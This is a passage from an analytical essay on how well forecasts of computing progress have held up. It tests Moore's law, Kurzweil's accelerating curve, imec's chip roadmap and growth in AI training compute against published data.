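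The two laws performed alike because output usually grows exponentially too. Suppose total output Q grows as e^(gt) while cost falls as e^(−rt). Then t is proportional to ln(Q)/g, and substituting this into the formula for cost gives

cost ∝ Q^(−r/g),

which is Wright's law. For example, if a product's cost falls by 10% a year and its total output doubles every three years, its cost also falls by about a quarter with each doubling of output. Both descriptions fit the same data.

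The difference matters for the claim that computing drives itself. If cost depends only on time, progress continues whatever customers and companies do, but if it depends on output, progress slows when sales do. Nagy and colleagues could not determine which is true because they had too few technologies whose output did not grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount, so using both gives a forecaster little protection against this error.

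### How large an error to expect

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the error of such forecasts. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + random shock.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. After a bad year, a technology in this model continues at its usual rate from its new level rather than catching up, so the shocks accumulate.

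A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it T years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **New shocks.** There are T of them, each with variance K², so together they add K²T.
- **A wrong drift.** An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by T, which adds K²T²/m to the variance.

The total variance of the error, measured in logarithms, is therefore about

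K²(T + T²/m).

In an example with invented numbers, a quantity grows with a drift of 0.35 a year, which doubles it about every two years. K is 0.2, m is 30, and the forecast covers 20 years. The expected growth is e^(0.35 × 20), or about 1,100-fold. The standard deviation is 0.2 × √(20 + 400/30) = 1.15, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.15, or about 3.2. Growth by that factor takes 3.3 years at the expected rate.

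So about two times in three, growth would be between 350-fold and 3,500-fold. That is a wide range for predicting how powerful a computer will be, but it corresponds to average doubling times between 1.7 and 2.4 years. A forecaster who misjudges computing power by a factor of three can be off by only about three years on when computers will reach the predicted level.

Applying the same formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for real technologies gives these errors for a 20-year forecast:

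| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | K | One standard deviation | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | factor of 3.8 | 2.7 |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | factor of 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | factor of 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | factor of 2.3 | 8.5 |

The cost of computer hardware is harder to forecast than the cost of solar panels, but the date when it will reach a given level is easier to forecast, because hardware improves so fast that a large error in the forecast cost equals only a few years of progress.

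### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the standard deviation in the invented example from a factor of 3.2 to about 4.8, or 4.5 years of progress.

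Forecasts also improved when they used more past data, at least up to 16 years, the limit of most of the tests. This is good evidence that many technologies improve at fairly steady rates, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had changed often. Experts do not always do better than such simple methods. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

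The test somewhat favors extrapolation, though. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear power, because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the results apply best to technologies that did keep improving. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, since they come from only 53 histories. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

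The formula also assumes that the drift stays the same. Farmer and Lafond's data contain some breaks, where a technology's rate of improvement changed, and these made the measured errors larger. But the formula does not predict when a break will happen. It applies only to the measure the forecaster has chosen. The cost of a transistor kept falling for years after clock speeds stalled, so a forecaster tracking only cost would not have noticed the stall.

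### Thirty gigahertz by 2010

In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted that by 2010 processors would have a clock speed of 30 gigahertz and 10 billion transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* compares this with what happened. Intel released a 3.8-gigahertz processor in November 2004, and ten years later no standard commercial processor ran even twice as fast, because heat had ended the rise in clock speeds.

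Gelsinger's number was a reasonable extrapolation at the time. According to Semiconductor Engineering, clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months for about fifteen years. Four more doublings after 2004 would have produced about 60 gigahertz in 2010, not the 10 or so that the article mistakenly gives for this trend. Even the slower rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, which fits the whole period since 1985, would have produced about 20 gigahertz.

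With fifteen years of data and a K of 0.2, the error formula gives an eight-year forecast a standard deviation of a factor of two. Processors in 2010 ran at roughly 4 gigahertz, so Gelsinger's forecast was too high by a factor of almost eight, or about three standard deviations. If the drift had stayed the same, about one in 700 forecasts should be at least that much too high. The industry's more cautious forecast of 10 gigahertz was too high by a factor of about three.

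Gelsinger's forecast for transistor counts was much more accurate than the one for clock speed. By 2015 manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a chip, so chips reached the predicted count at most about five years late. Both forecasts extended trends that had been steady for many years, but the one for clock speed depended on chips staying cool enough.

### What the roadmaps got right and wrong

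The industry's roadmaps around 2000 were wrong in both directions. New generations of chips tended to reach production sooner than planned. But according to Semiconductor Engineering, one widely used roadmap forecast was that SRAM would fill 94% of a chip's area by 2014. The forecasters had expected designers to run out of uses for more logic, but designers found many when clock speeds stopped rising.

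Later roadmaps have been too optimistic about feature size. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the current version of these documents, once projected a half-pitch of 8 nanometers for 2028. It now projects 8 nanometers for 2033 and 7 nanometers for 2034. The 8-nanometer date has slipped five years, although the original projection was made less than a decade before 2028.

The roadmap attributes part of the delay to better alternatives. Moving power lines to the back of the chip and packaging several chips together both reduce the need for finer lines, just as multiple exposures had earlier let chipmakers put off EUV. These alternatives are progress, but the half-pitch forecast was still wrong, as were the forecasts that optical lithography would end, which also failed because engineers found another way.

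Some forecasters make more cautious claims. In *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing*, which covers 2023–2030, Ungerer, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) preferred the word "vision" to "roadmap" because dates so far ahead are hard to predict and their group had no direct control over whether the plans would be carried out. They thought new materials such as graphene might allow much faster clocks, but could not tell which of the many candidate technologies would succeed.

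Forecasts do seem to be more accurate when the forecaster has some control over the outcome. Ungerer and colleagues also report that the US Department of Energy planned to have at least one exascale supercomputer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second, in 2021 or 2022. The department was paying for the machine, and its Frontier supercomputer reached that speed in 2022.

### A 2021 forecast, graded four years later

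In late 2021 one technology essayist argued that chips still had a lot of room to improve. The essayist claimed that transistors were shrinking faster than many people thought, that the supposed physical limits were further away than they looked, and that companies had the money and motive to build bigger systems if shrinking stopped anyway. Four years later the essayist graded these claims.

The essay was most clearly right about money, because companies spent far more on computing for AI. They also connected chips into much larger systems, as the essay had expected. DRAM density kept rising slowly, although the essay had described DRAM as no longer improving.

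The worst forecast was for SRAM. Its density nearly stopped rising, which the essayist had not expected but admitted should have been obvious. The essay was also too optimistic about how much logic density would rise. It mistakenly relied on new kinds of memory that keep their data without power. Several looked promising in 2021, but there has been little news of them since, and 3D XPoint, one of the best known, is no longer sold. The essayist had assumed that with so many candidates at least one would probably work, but later concluded that new devices fail far too often to assume this. Tesla's D1 chip for training AI, which the essay had featured prominently, also failed.

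One reader of the original essay made a forecast that is easier to check, giving widely available AI chips a 65% chance of a tenfold gain in operations per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. By late 2025, according to a rough estimate the essayist got from an AI model, the gain was about 2.9-fold and on course for about eightfold by 2028. Comparing chips is difficult because newer ones do more of their work with shorter, less precise numbers.

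Forecasters rarely publish such reviews, which are useful, but people can be generous when they grade their own forecasts. Many of the essay's claims had no date or number. The essayist called the claim that stacking could improve chips by orders of magnitude still too speculative to judge. That claim has no deadline by which it could prove false, so it should not count as a successful forecast.

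### imec's plan to 2038

The longest detailed plan now available comes from imec, a Belgian research institute where rival chipmakers and their suppliers develop manufacturing methods together. In May 2026 it published a new roadmap from today's 2 nm generation, N2, to one called A2, expected around 2041. The "A" stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer, but like the earlier names, these are not literal measurements.

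The measurements in the roadmap are more informative. Designers build logic circuits from small standard blocks called cells. A cell's width depends mainly on the distance between neighboring gates. Its height depends on how many wires cross it and how far apart they are. In N2, six wires spaced 22 nanometers apart make a cell 132 nanometers high, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). With further figures from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), the plan looks like this:

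| Generation | Expected | Distance between gates | Cell height | Area relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

Each area is the product of the two dimensions. By this measure, density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. That is close to the pace of TSMC's step from 5 nm to 3 nm. Doubling every two years would multiply density by 64 in that time. If the node names were measurements, the change from 2 nm to 0.3 nm would multiply it by 44. So imec forecasts continued growth, but much slower than Moore's law.

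Most of this growth comes from shorter cells. The distance between gates stays at about 42 nanometers from A10, around 2030, until A5. The headline of *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes the greater importance of cell size as a redefinition of Moore's law. This changes the measure again, although engineers can at least check cell size on a finished chip.

The lines also have to get finer. The roadmap has wires 12 to 16 nanometers apart in A3, a half-pitch of 6 to 8 nanometers. The newest EUV machines, with a numerical aperture of 0.55, can print a half-pitch of 8 nanometers in one exposure. Reaching 6 would take either several exposures or a machine with a numerical aperture of about 0.75, which so far exists only on ASML's roadmap.

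### Stacked transistors and channels a few atoms thick

Cells can become this short only if chipmakers change how they arrange transistors. CMOS circuits use transistors in pairs, an n-type that conducts when its gate voltage is high and a p-type that conducts when it is low. Today the two sit side by side, but in a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) one sits on top of the other, so a cell needs to be only about three wires high. Intel's experiments suggest that this would make logic circuits 30 to 50% smaller, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*.

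So far, CFETs exist only in laboratories. TSMC has built a test circuit with about 1,000 of these transistors, while a modern processor has billions. IBM calls its version of stacked transistors "nanostack" and hopes to begin production in five years at the earliest. *IBM and Siemens collaborate to advance nanostack chip architecture* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the two companies are working on the remaining design, simulation and production problems.

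imec itself has become less confident about the date. In the middle of 2026 it expected CFETs around 2033, in the A7 generation. In November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that they would not be in commercial use until 2036, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. No company has announced a production schedule. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* also describes another option for A7, in which designers divide a chip into layers and make each with the process that suits it best.

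An earlier imec roadmap, from about 2022, makes it possible to measure how far the dates have moved. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* gives the original ones:

| Milestone | Date given about 2022 | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm generation, with gates all around the channel | 2024 | volume production began in 2025 |
| A7 generation | about 2030 | about 2033 |
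| Stacked transistors | about 2032 | 2036 |
| A2 generation | 2036 | about 2041 |

The production date for 2 nm, given in van Gerven's *Imec reworks forksheet to ease GAA manufacturability* (2025), was only a year late. The old roadmap also expected EUV machines with the 0.55 aperture to be ready for mass production in 2026, and Intel's passed its acceptance test in December 2025. More distant goals slipped much further. Stacked transistors were ten years away in 2022 and still are. The slip may be even larger, because *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a 2028 date for them from another of imec's earlier roadmaps.

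Imec plans, in the last stage of its roadmap, to replace the silicon in the channel with two-dimensional materials, which are only a few atoms thick. Like the newer transistor shapes, such thin channels give the gate better control, so they can be shorter. In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC made both n-type and p-type transistors from these materials on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. The transistors were 50 nanometers apart, with gates 28 nanometers long, and 94% of them worked (James, 2026, *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*).

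Wang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML and Imec push 2D transistors toward manufacturing*, calls this a step from laboratory devices toward manufacturing. This matters because many earlier experiments made single devices by methods that no factory could use. But the spacing is no better than that of the silicon transistors in N2, and having 94% of the transistors work is far too low for a product. If failures are independent, a circuit of 100 such transistors has a 0.2% chance of having no faulty ones.

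The next generation or two in imec's plan mostly use transistors that factories already make, and comparable dates in the 2022 roadmap were right to within about a year. The generations planned for after 2030 need devices that nobody has yet manufactured in quantity. Over about four years, all the post-2030 dates that can be compared with the 2022 roadmap have moved back by three to five years, so it makes sense to treat the post-2030 dates as the earliest possible ones.

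## The longer curve of computing power per dollar

imec's roadmap covers one technology, the silicon transistor, and forecasts slower progress than in the past. Kurzweil's case for a single trend doesn't depend on that technology. He measures how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, and by his figures that number was already rising long before anyone made a chip.

### Five technologies on one curve

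Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by the computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The series starts with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. It continues through a relay machine used for wartime codebreaking, the vacuum-tube computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the transistor computers used in the first space launches, and ends with personal computers built from chips. Kurzweil prefers this measure to transistor counts because it also includes gains from better design, such as running several calculations at once.

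By Kurzweil's reading of the chart, the doubling time fell from three years to two around 1950, and to one year some time after 1966. He fitted this formula to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The curve gives about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time shortens from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2025. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

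### Why growth would speed up

Kurzweil's feedback loop accelerates only because he assumes that spending on computation grows exponentially too. If spending grows as e^(nt), the knowledge of how to build computers, W, follows

dW/dt = c₁c₂e^(nt)W,

so the growth rate of W rises at the rate n. (Kurzweil made a slip in solving this. His written answer simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which accelerates more gently, but the equation does lead to a double exponential.)

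The fitted curve's growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2% a year, so under Kurzweil's model spending on computation should have grown by only 1.2% a year. But chip sales alone grew by about 5% a year from 1996 to 2016, according to Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). If spending grew by 5% a year, the model's growth rate would double every 14 years and rise about 150-fold in a century. The feedback, if it exists, must therefore be much weaker than in Kurzweil's equations, which agrees with the evidence that each doubling of chip density took more researchers than the last.

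### Two centuries of prices

In an independent test, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices with a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Since no single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, he linked several measures, from addition speed to modern test programs, into one index. To check whether linking them had made the index inaccurate, he had a Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this direct test, compared with 410 billion times according to the index.

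By 2006, calculating by computer was about seven trillion times cheaper than calculating by hand, and nearly all of that drop in cost came after the Second World War. Nordhaus's best estimate for the start of rapid progress is 1944, though neighboring years fit the data almost as well. He found no statistically clear fall in cost before then. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five.

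By contrast, Kurzweil's formula implies that computing became about 6,000 times cheaper between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus included operating costs as well as the price of the machine, which probably explains part of the difference. Nordhaus's early data are rough, and some estimates of speed differ by a factor of three, but errors of that size cannot explain a gap of several thousand times. The electromechanical part of Kurzweil's curve is therefore doubtful.

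The part after 1945 is much stronger. Costs fell quickly through vacuum tubes, single transistors and chips, and they were already halving about every two years before the microprocessor. This is the best evidence for a trend that outlasts any one technology. But the pace did not rise steadily, as these doubling times for computing power per dollar show:

| Period | Nordhaus | Kurzweil's formula, middle of period |
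|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Progress slowed for three decades in a row and then became more than three times as fast. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between them. The apparent trend depends on the years examined, with strong acceleration from 1975 to 1995 but a slowdown from 1945 to 1985.

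### Faster than exponential

Kurzweil is nevertheless right that a constant doubling time fits the long record poorly. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers the storage, transmission and processing of information, each measured by performance and by performance per dollar. Five of these six series go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues used only record-setting machines and could reject a constant doubling time in all six series.

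The first formula fitted to the data has a doubling time that shortens by the same amount every year. If the doubling time starts at four years and shortens by six months each decade, it reaches zero after eighty years, and performance becomes infinite. This is the earlier equation dW/dt = kWᵃ with a above 1. Real machines cannot reach infinite performance, so such growth has to break down first. The estimated dates for reaching infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

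Kurzweil's double exponential fitted about as well, and so did two ordinary exponentials with a break between them, much like the break Nordhaus found. On a standard score that penalizes extra parameters, the two exponentials did better than the shrinking doubling time in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's formula did worse than it in four. The differences were too small to settle which formula is right.

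The choice matters a great deal for forecasts, because two exponentials imply no further acceleration after the break. The data are of little use here because they come from a collection published in 2006 and so end at about the time clock speeds stalled. Nagy and colleagues also warn that a close fit to past data is an unreliable guide to future trends.

### The slowdown after 2005 and the present rate

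Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For CPUs, they combined scores on a standard set of test programs with the chips' prices. On average across four versions of the test, performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and only every 21 years from 2015 to 2022.

That last average combines very different results. Performance per dollar still doubled about every six years when measured by how many integer tasks a processor completes in a given time, which favors processors with more cores. But computing became about 15% more expensive each year when measured by the speed of a single scientific calculation. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and other heavy computing may have raised prices. They date the slowdown to the mid-2010s in their summary, but their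 CPU figures show another one after 2005.

GPUs did better, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from then until 2022. The growth in performance per dollar for computing as a whole therefore depends on how much of it GPUs do. The combined figure would have doubled every 16 years after 2015 if the GPU share had reached 5% by 2022, and every 3.6 years if it had reached 50%.

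Performance per dollar has since risen faster for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It improves little for a single model while that model is on sale. For example, Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

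Twelve quarters of data with one big jump are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. But a longer comparison suggests a similar pace. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in about nine years, or again one doubling every 1.7 years.

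Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives the 49% figure, but the sales data behind it end in 2025, and Epoch AI uses one fixed price for nearly every chip. The figure therefore would not reflect any change since late 2025 in what chipmakers pay for memory or charge their customers.

### Kurzweil's formula, 25 years later

Kurzweil published his formula in 2001, so it can now be checked against actual results. For dates from 2000 on, he counted the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The 8-bit operations of AI chips are a fair match for these calculations. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 comes to about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ such operations per second for $1,000.

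The formula predicts 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second per $1,000 for 2025, almost 300 times the actual figure, or about 150 times after adjusting for inflation since 2001. It predicted that computing would reach its actual 2025 level in 2017 or 2018, seven or eight years too early. It also predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, by about 2023. At the present rate of improvement, that will happen in about 2037.

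An error of eight years is not terrible for a 25-year forecast, but the acceleration that Kurzweil added to the trend made his forecast worse. A simpler forecast did much better. Starting from the formula's value for 2000 and doubling it every 18 months, the popular version of Moore's law at the time, gives 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for 2025, which is within a factor of two of the actual figure.

In 2023 an online essayist defended the accelerating curve by adding a $270 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and judging it to be on trend, with a doubling time of 0.93 years and falling. The essayist estimated that computing would become about ten times cheaper by 2030 at a steady rate and about a thousand times cheaper on the accelerating curve, though Kurzweil's own formula gives only about 260 times for those seven years. The essayist didn't want to bet against a curve that had lasted 123 years, and argued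 that extrapolating a constant rate for a decade would always have given too low a prediction.

Nordhaus's data contradict this. Forecasts made in 1955, 1965, 1975 or 1995 by extending the previous decade's rate would have been too high, as would forecasts for CPUs made the same way in 2005 or 2015. The first results since 2023 also fit the steady rate better. At that rate, tenfold every seven years, computing power per dollar would have grown about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. On the accelerating curve, with a doubling time of 0.93 years, it would have grown nearly eightfold. Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold. The comparison is rough because that average covers data-center chips rather than gaming graphics cards, but computing power per dollar would need a very large jump to reach the accelerating curve by 2030.

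### How the measure moves the curve

Tuomi complained that people had stretched Moore's argument about manufacturing costs to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and social development, "often far beyond the validity of the original assumptions." Kurzweil says openly that he uses a different measure, computing power per dollar. But it can be calculated in different ways, and each choice can move a point on the chart further than several years of progress would.

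The curve depends partly on which machines are plotted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for gamers, cost $1,600 and performed about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations a second. The H100 cost around $30,000 and performed about 67 trillion. The gaming card therefore delivered about 24 times as much of this arithmetic per dollar. That gap equals seven or eight years of progress at the present rate, though buyers of the H100 also pay for faster AI arithmetic and for connections that let thousands of chips work together. Nordhaus similarly found that a personal computer from 2004 was about 34 times cheaper than a supercomputer from 2002 for the same performance.

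The price also depends on what is counted. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, but the Dell computer containing it cost $809, so an index of computer prices and an index of processor prices can change at different rates. Epoch AI counts what a chip's owner pays, which for Nvidia's chips includes the company's large profit margin. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only for having them made, which is one reason Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. If Nvidia cut its margin, the curve would rise without any progress in technology. None of these prices includes electricity or cooling.

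The measured rate of improvement also depends on the task. Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 computers over eleven months. Performance per dollar improved by 24% a year on one set and 38% on the other. Statistical agencies use a different method, valuing a computer mainly by its components. Between 1969 and 2004, the official US price index for computers, adjusted for general inflation, fell by a factor of about 3,000. At the rate Nordhaus measured, it would have fallen by a factor of about 50 million.

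For AI, researchers can also measure the price of a finished piece of work. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Hardware that improves by 49% a year can explain only a small part of that fall. Most of the rest must come from better software and models, or from sellers accepting less for the same work.

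Finally, chipmakers have changed what counts as a calculation. AI systems work well with short, imprecise numbers, and circuits for short numbers are smaller and faster. An H100 can do about 67 trillion general calculations a second with 32-bit numbers, but nearly 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers in its AI circuits. The advertised figure is double that, because it applies to calculations in which half the numbers are zero and can be skipped. Plotting 32-bit arithmetic for older chips and the advertised figure for the H100 makes the improvement look almost 60 times larger than it would with 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

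There are two ways to avoid this. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic throughout, which keeps the measure consistent but leaves out much of what AI developers gained. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the score unchanged. The H100's special circuits still raise its score about sevenfold on this measure, because they increase speed by far more than they reduce the number of bits. That gain helps AI but not software that needs 32-bit precision.

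### The sixth technology

Kurzweil expected chips to reach their limit by 2019 because he thought their features would then be only a few atoms wide. He expected their three-dimensional successor, the sixth technology, to compute with molecules. His favorite candidate was the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms. He calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuits would be a million times as powerful as a human brain.

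Around 2002, Kurzweil expected the move to the third dimension in "ten or 15 years," or between 2012 and 2017. Kurzweil (2007) said that a nanotube-based circuit was "due to hit the market next year." But in 2021 Thompson and Spanuth still listed nanotubes among the technologies that people were only discussing as possible successors.

Kurzweil correctly predicted that chips would improve more slowly by 2019. He was wrong about the reason, since transistor gates are still dozens of atoms long, and wrong that a replacement technology would be ready. Manufacturers stack memory chips, and imec expects stacked transistors in 2036, but both are made of silicon and extend the fifth technology. They count as the sixth only if "three-dimensional" is read loosely.

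GPUs, a different design for flat silicon chips, helped most. Kurzweil had written that the brain gets its power from doing many things at once in three dimensions. GPUs also do many things at once, though in two dimensions, and they kept performance per dollar rising when CPUs had nearly stopped improving. But Kurzweil's argument needs a new technology to prevent any slowdown, and between 2015 and 2022 even GPUs improved at only about a quarter of the rate his formula required.

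### A fast lane and a slow lane

If GPUs improve and CPUs barely do, computing power per dollar may no longer make sense as a single quantity. Thompson and Spanuth argue that it made sense for decades because nearly everyone used the same general-purpose processors, so every sale helped pay for a better model, which attracted more buyers. When progress slows, customers replace their machines less often, and those who can switch to specialized chips do, so less money is left to improve the processors that everybody else still uses.

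They explain why this did not happen earlier. At the peak of Moore's law, the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors rose by 48% a year. A specialized chip that was twice as fast lost its lead in under two years, hardly enough time to earn back a design cost of tens of millions of dollars. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the same lead lasts nine years. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a buyer would need before a special design paid off:

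| Advantage of the specialized chip | General processors improve 48% a year | General processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | about 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |
| 100 times as fast | about 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |

Not everyone can switch to specialized chips. These chips help most when a program repeats the same predictable steps on a lot of data and rarely accesses memory. Databases don't fit that pattern. A scientist with an unusual calculation may need too few chips to justify designing one, and thousands of small users with the same need would have trouble organizing a joint order.

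The AI boom bears out the main prediction. Epoch AI finds that AI chips improve by 49% a year, almost exactly the rate general-purpose processors used to achieve, while Coyle and Hampton's average for CPUs from 2015 to 2022 was only about 3%. Over ten years at these rates, AI chips would improve 54-fold and CPUs less than 1.4-fold.

But about 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025 went to a few closely related Nvidia chips, so computing has not split into many small markets. Nvidia's GPUs can run many kinds of parallel program, and they have become a new shared platform with their own cycle, in which AI sales pay for the next generation.

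That cycle also contradicted Thompson and Spanuth's economic forecast. The cost of developing and equipping a leading chip factory had been rising by 13% a year, while chip sales had been rising by 5%, and the number of companies with such a factory had fallen from 25 to four in little more than a decade. They calculated that if those trends continued, the market would support only one leading manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They expected chipmakers to avoid this by releasing new generations of chips much more slowly.

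Sales did not keep growing at 5%. Quarterly spending on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. At the end of 2026, TSMC and Intel are producing their newest generations, and imec's members are planning several more. The forecast's deadline is 2032, so it could still come true, but only if spending on AI fell sharply.

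## How AI computing grew faster than chips improved

AI companies paid for the newest generations of chips because they wanted to train larger models. The computation they use to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. That is far faster than any of the chip trends, and better chips explain only a small part of the growth.

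### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The number of operations in a training run equals the money spent on it times the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI's estimates are that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and that a dollar's worth of AI chips performs 1.49 times as much each year. Together these give

1.49 × 3.5 ≈ 5.2,

close to the fivefold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the share of better chips is ln 1.49 / ln 5.2, or 0.40 / 1.65, which is about a quarter. The rest is spending. On a constant budget, training compute would have doubled every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

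The match is somewhat less reliable than it looks, because the figure for training compute starts in 2020 and the one for chips in 2023. At the slower pace of GPUs from 2015 to 2022, a doubling every 3.7 years, chips would account for only about an eighth of the growth.

Epoch AI's chip sales data allow a check over a single period. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose more than 15-fold, while average performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Better chips again account for about a quarter of the growth.

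The extra money paid for more chips and for longer runs. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training a leading model has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs can't help for much longer. A company that wants a model by a fixed date can start now or wait for better chips and methods. Suppose the useful work it can do per month grows at a rate g. A run of length L that ends on the chosen date then completes work proportional to

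L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months. In this simple model, that corresponds to useful work per month growing 3.8-fold a year. Leading runs should reach nine months around 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from 2025 to 2029. If companies then kept adding computing power at the old pace, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

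### Before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the number of operations used to train 123 milestone systems since 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as computing got cheaper, so a researcher on a fixed budget could have kept up. This doubling time is based on only 19 systems over 58 years.

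Training compute began growing faster around 2010, as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. From then until 2022, it doubled about every six months. There was no sudden jump at the start, and dating the new trend from 2010 or 2012 makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

Sevilla and colleagues date the start of a third era to late 2015, when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became the first of a group of much larger systems. Big companies paid for these systems, which used 10 to 100 times as much computation as systems on the existing trend. The boundary of this group is uncertain because Sevilla and colleagues chose its members by intuition and justified the choice with a statistical threshold afterward.

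Researchers who used different samples found very different growth rates. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Alex Lyzhov added seven later systems and thought growth had stalled, because the largest model of 2020 used only 1.5 times as much computation as the largest of 2017.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
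| All systems, 1952–2010 | 21 months | 7-fold |
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 200,000-fold |
| Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 1,500-fold |
| Very large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 70-fold |
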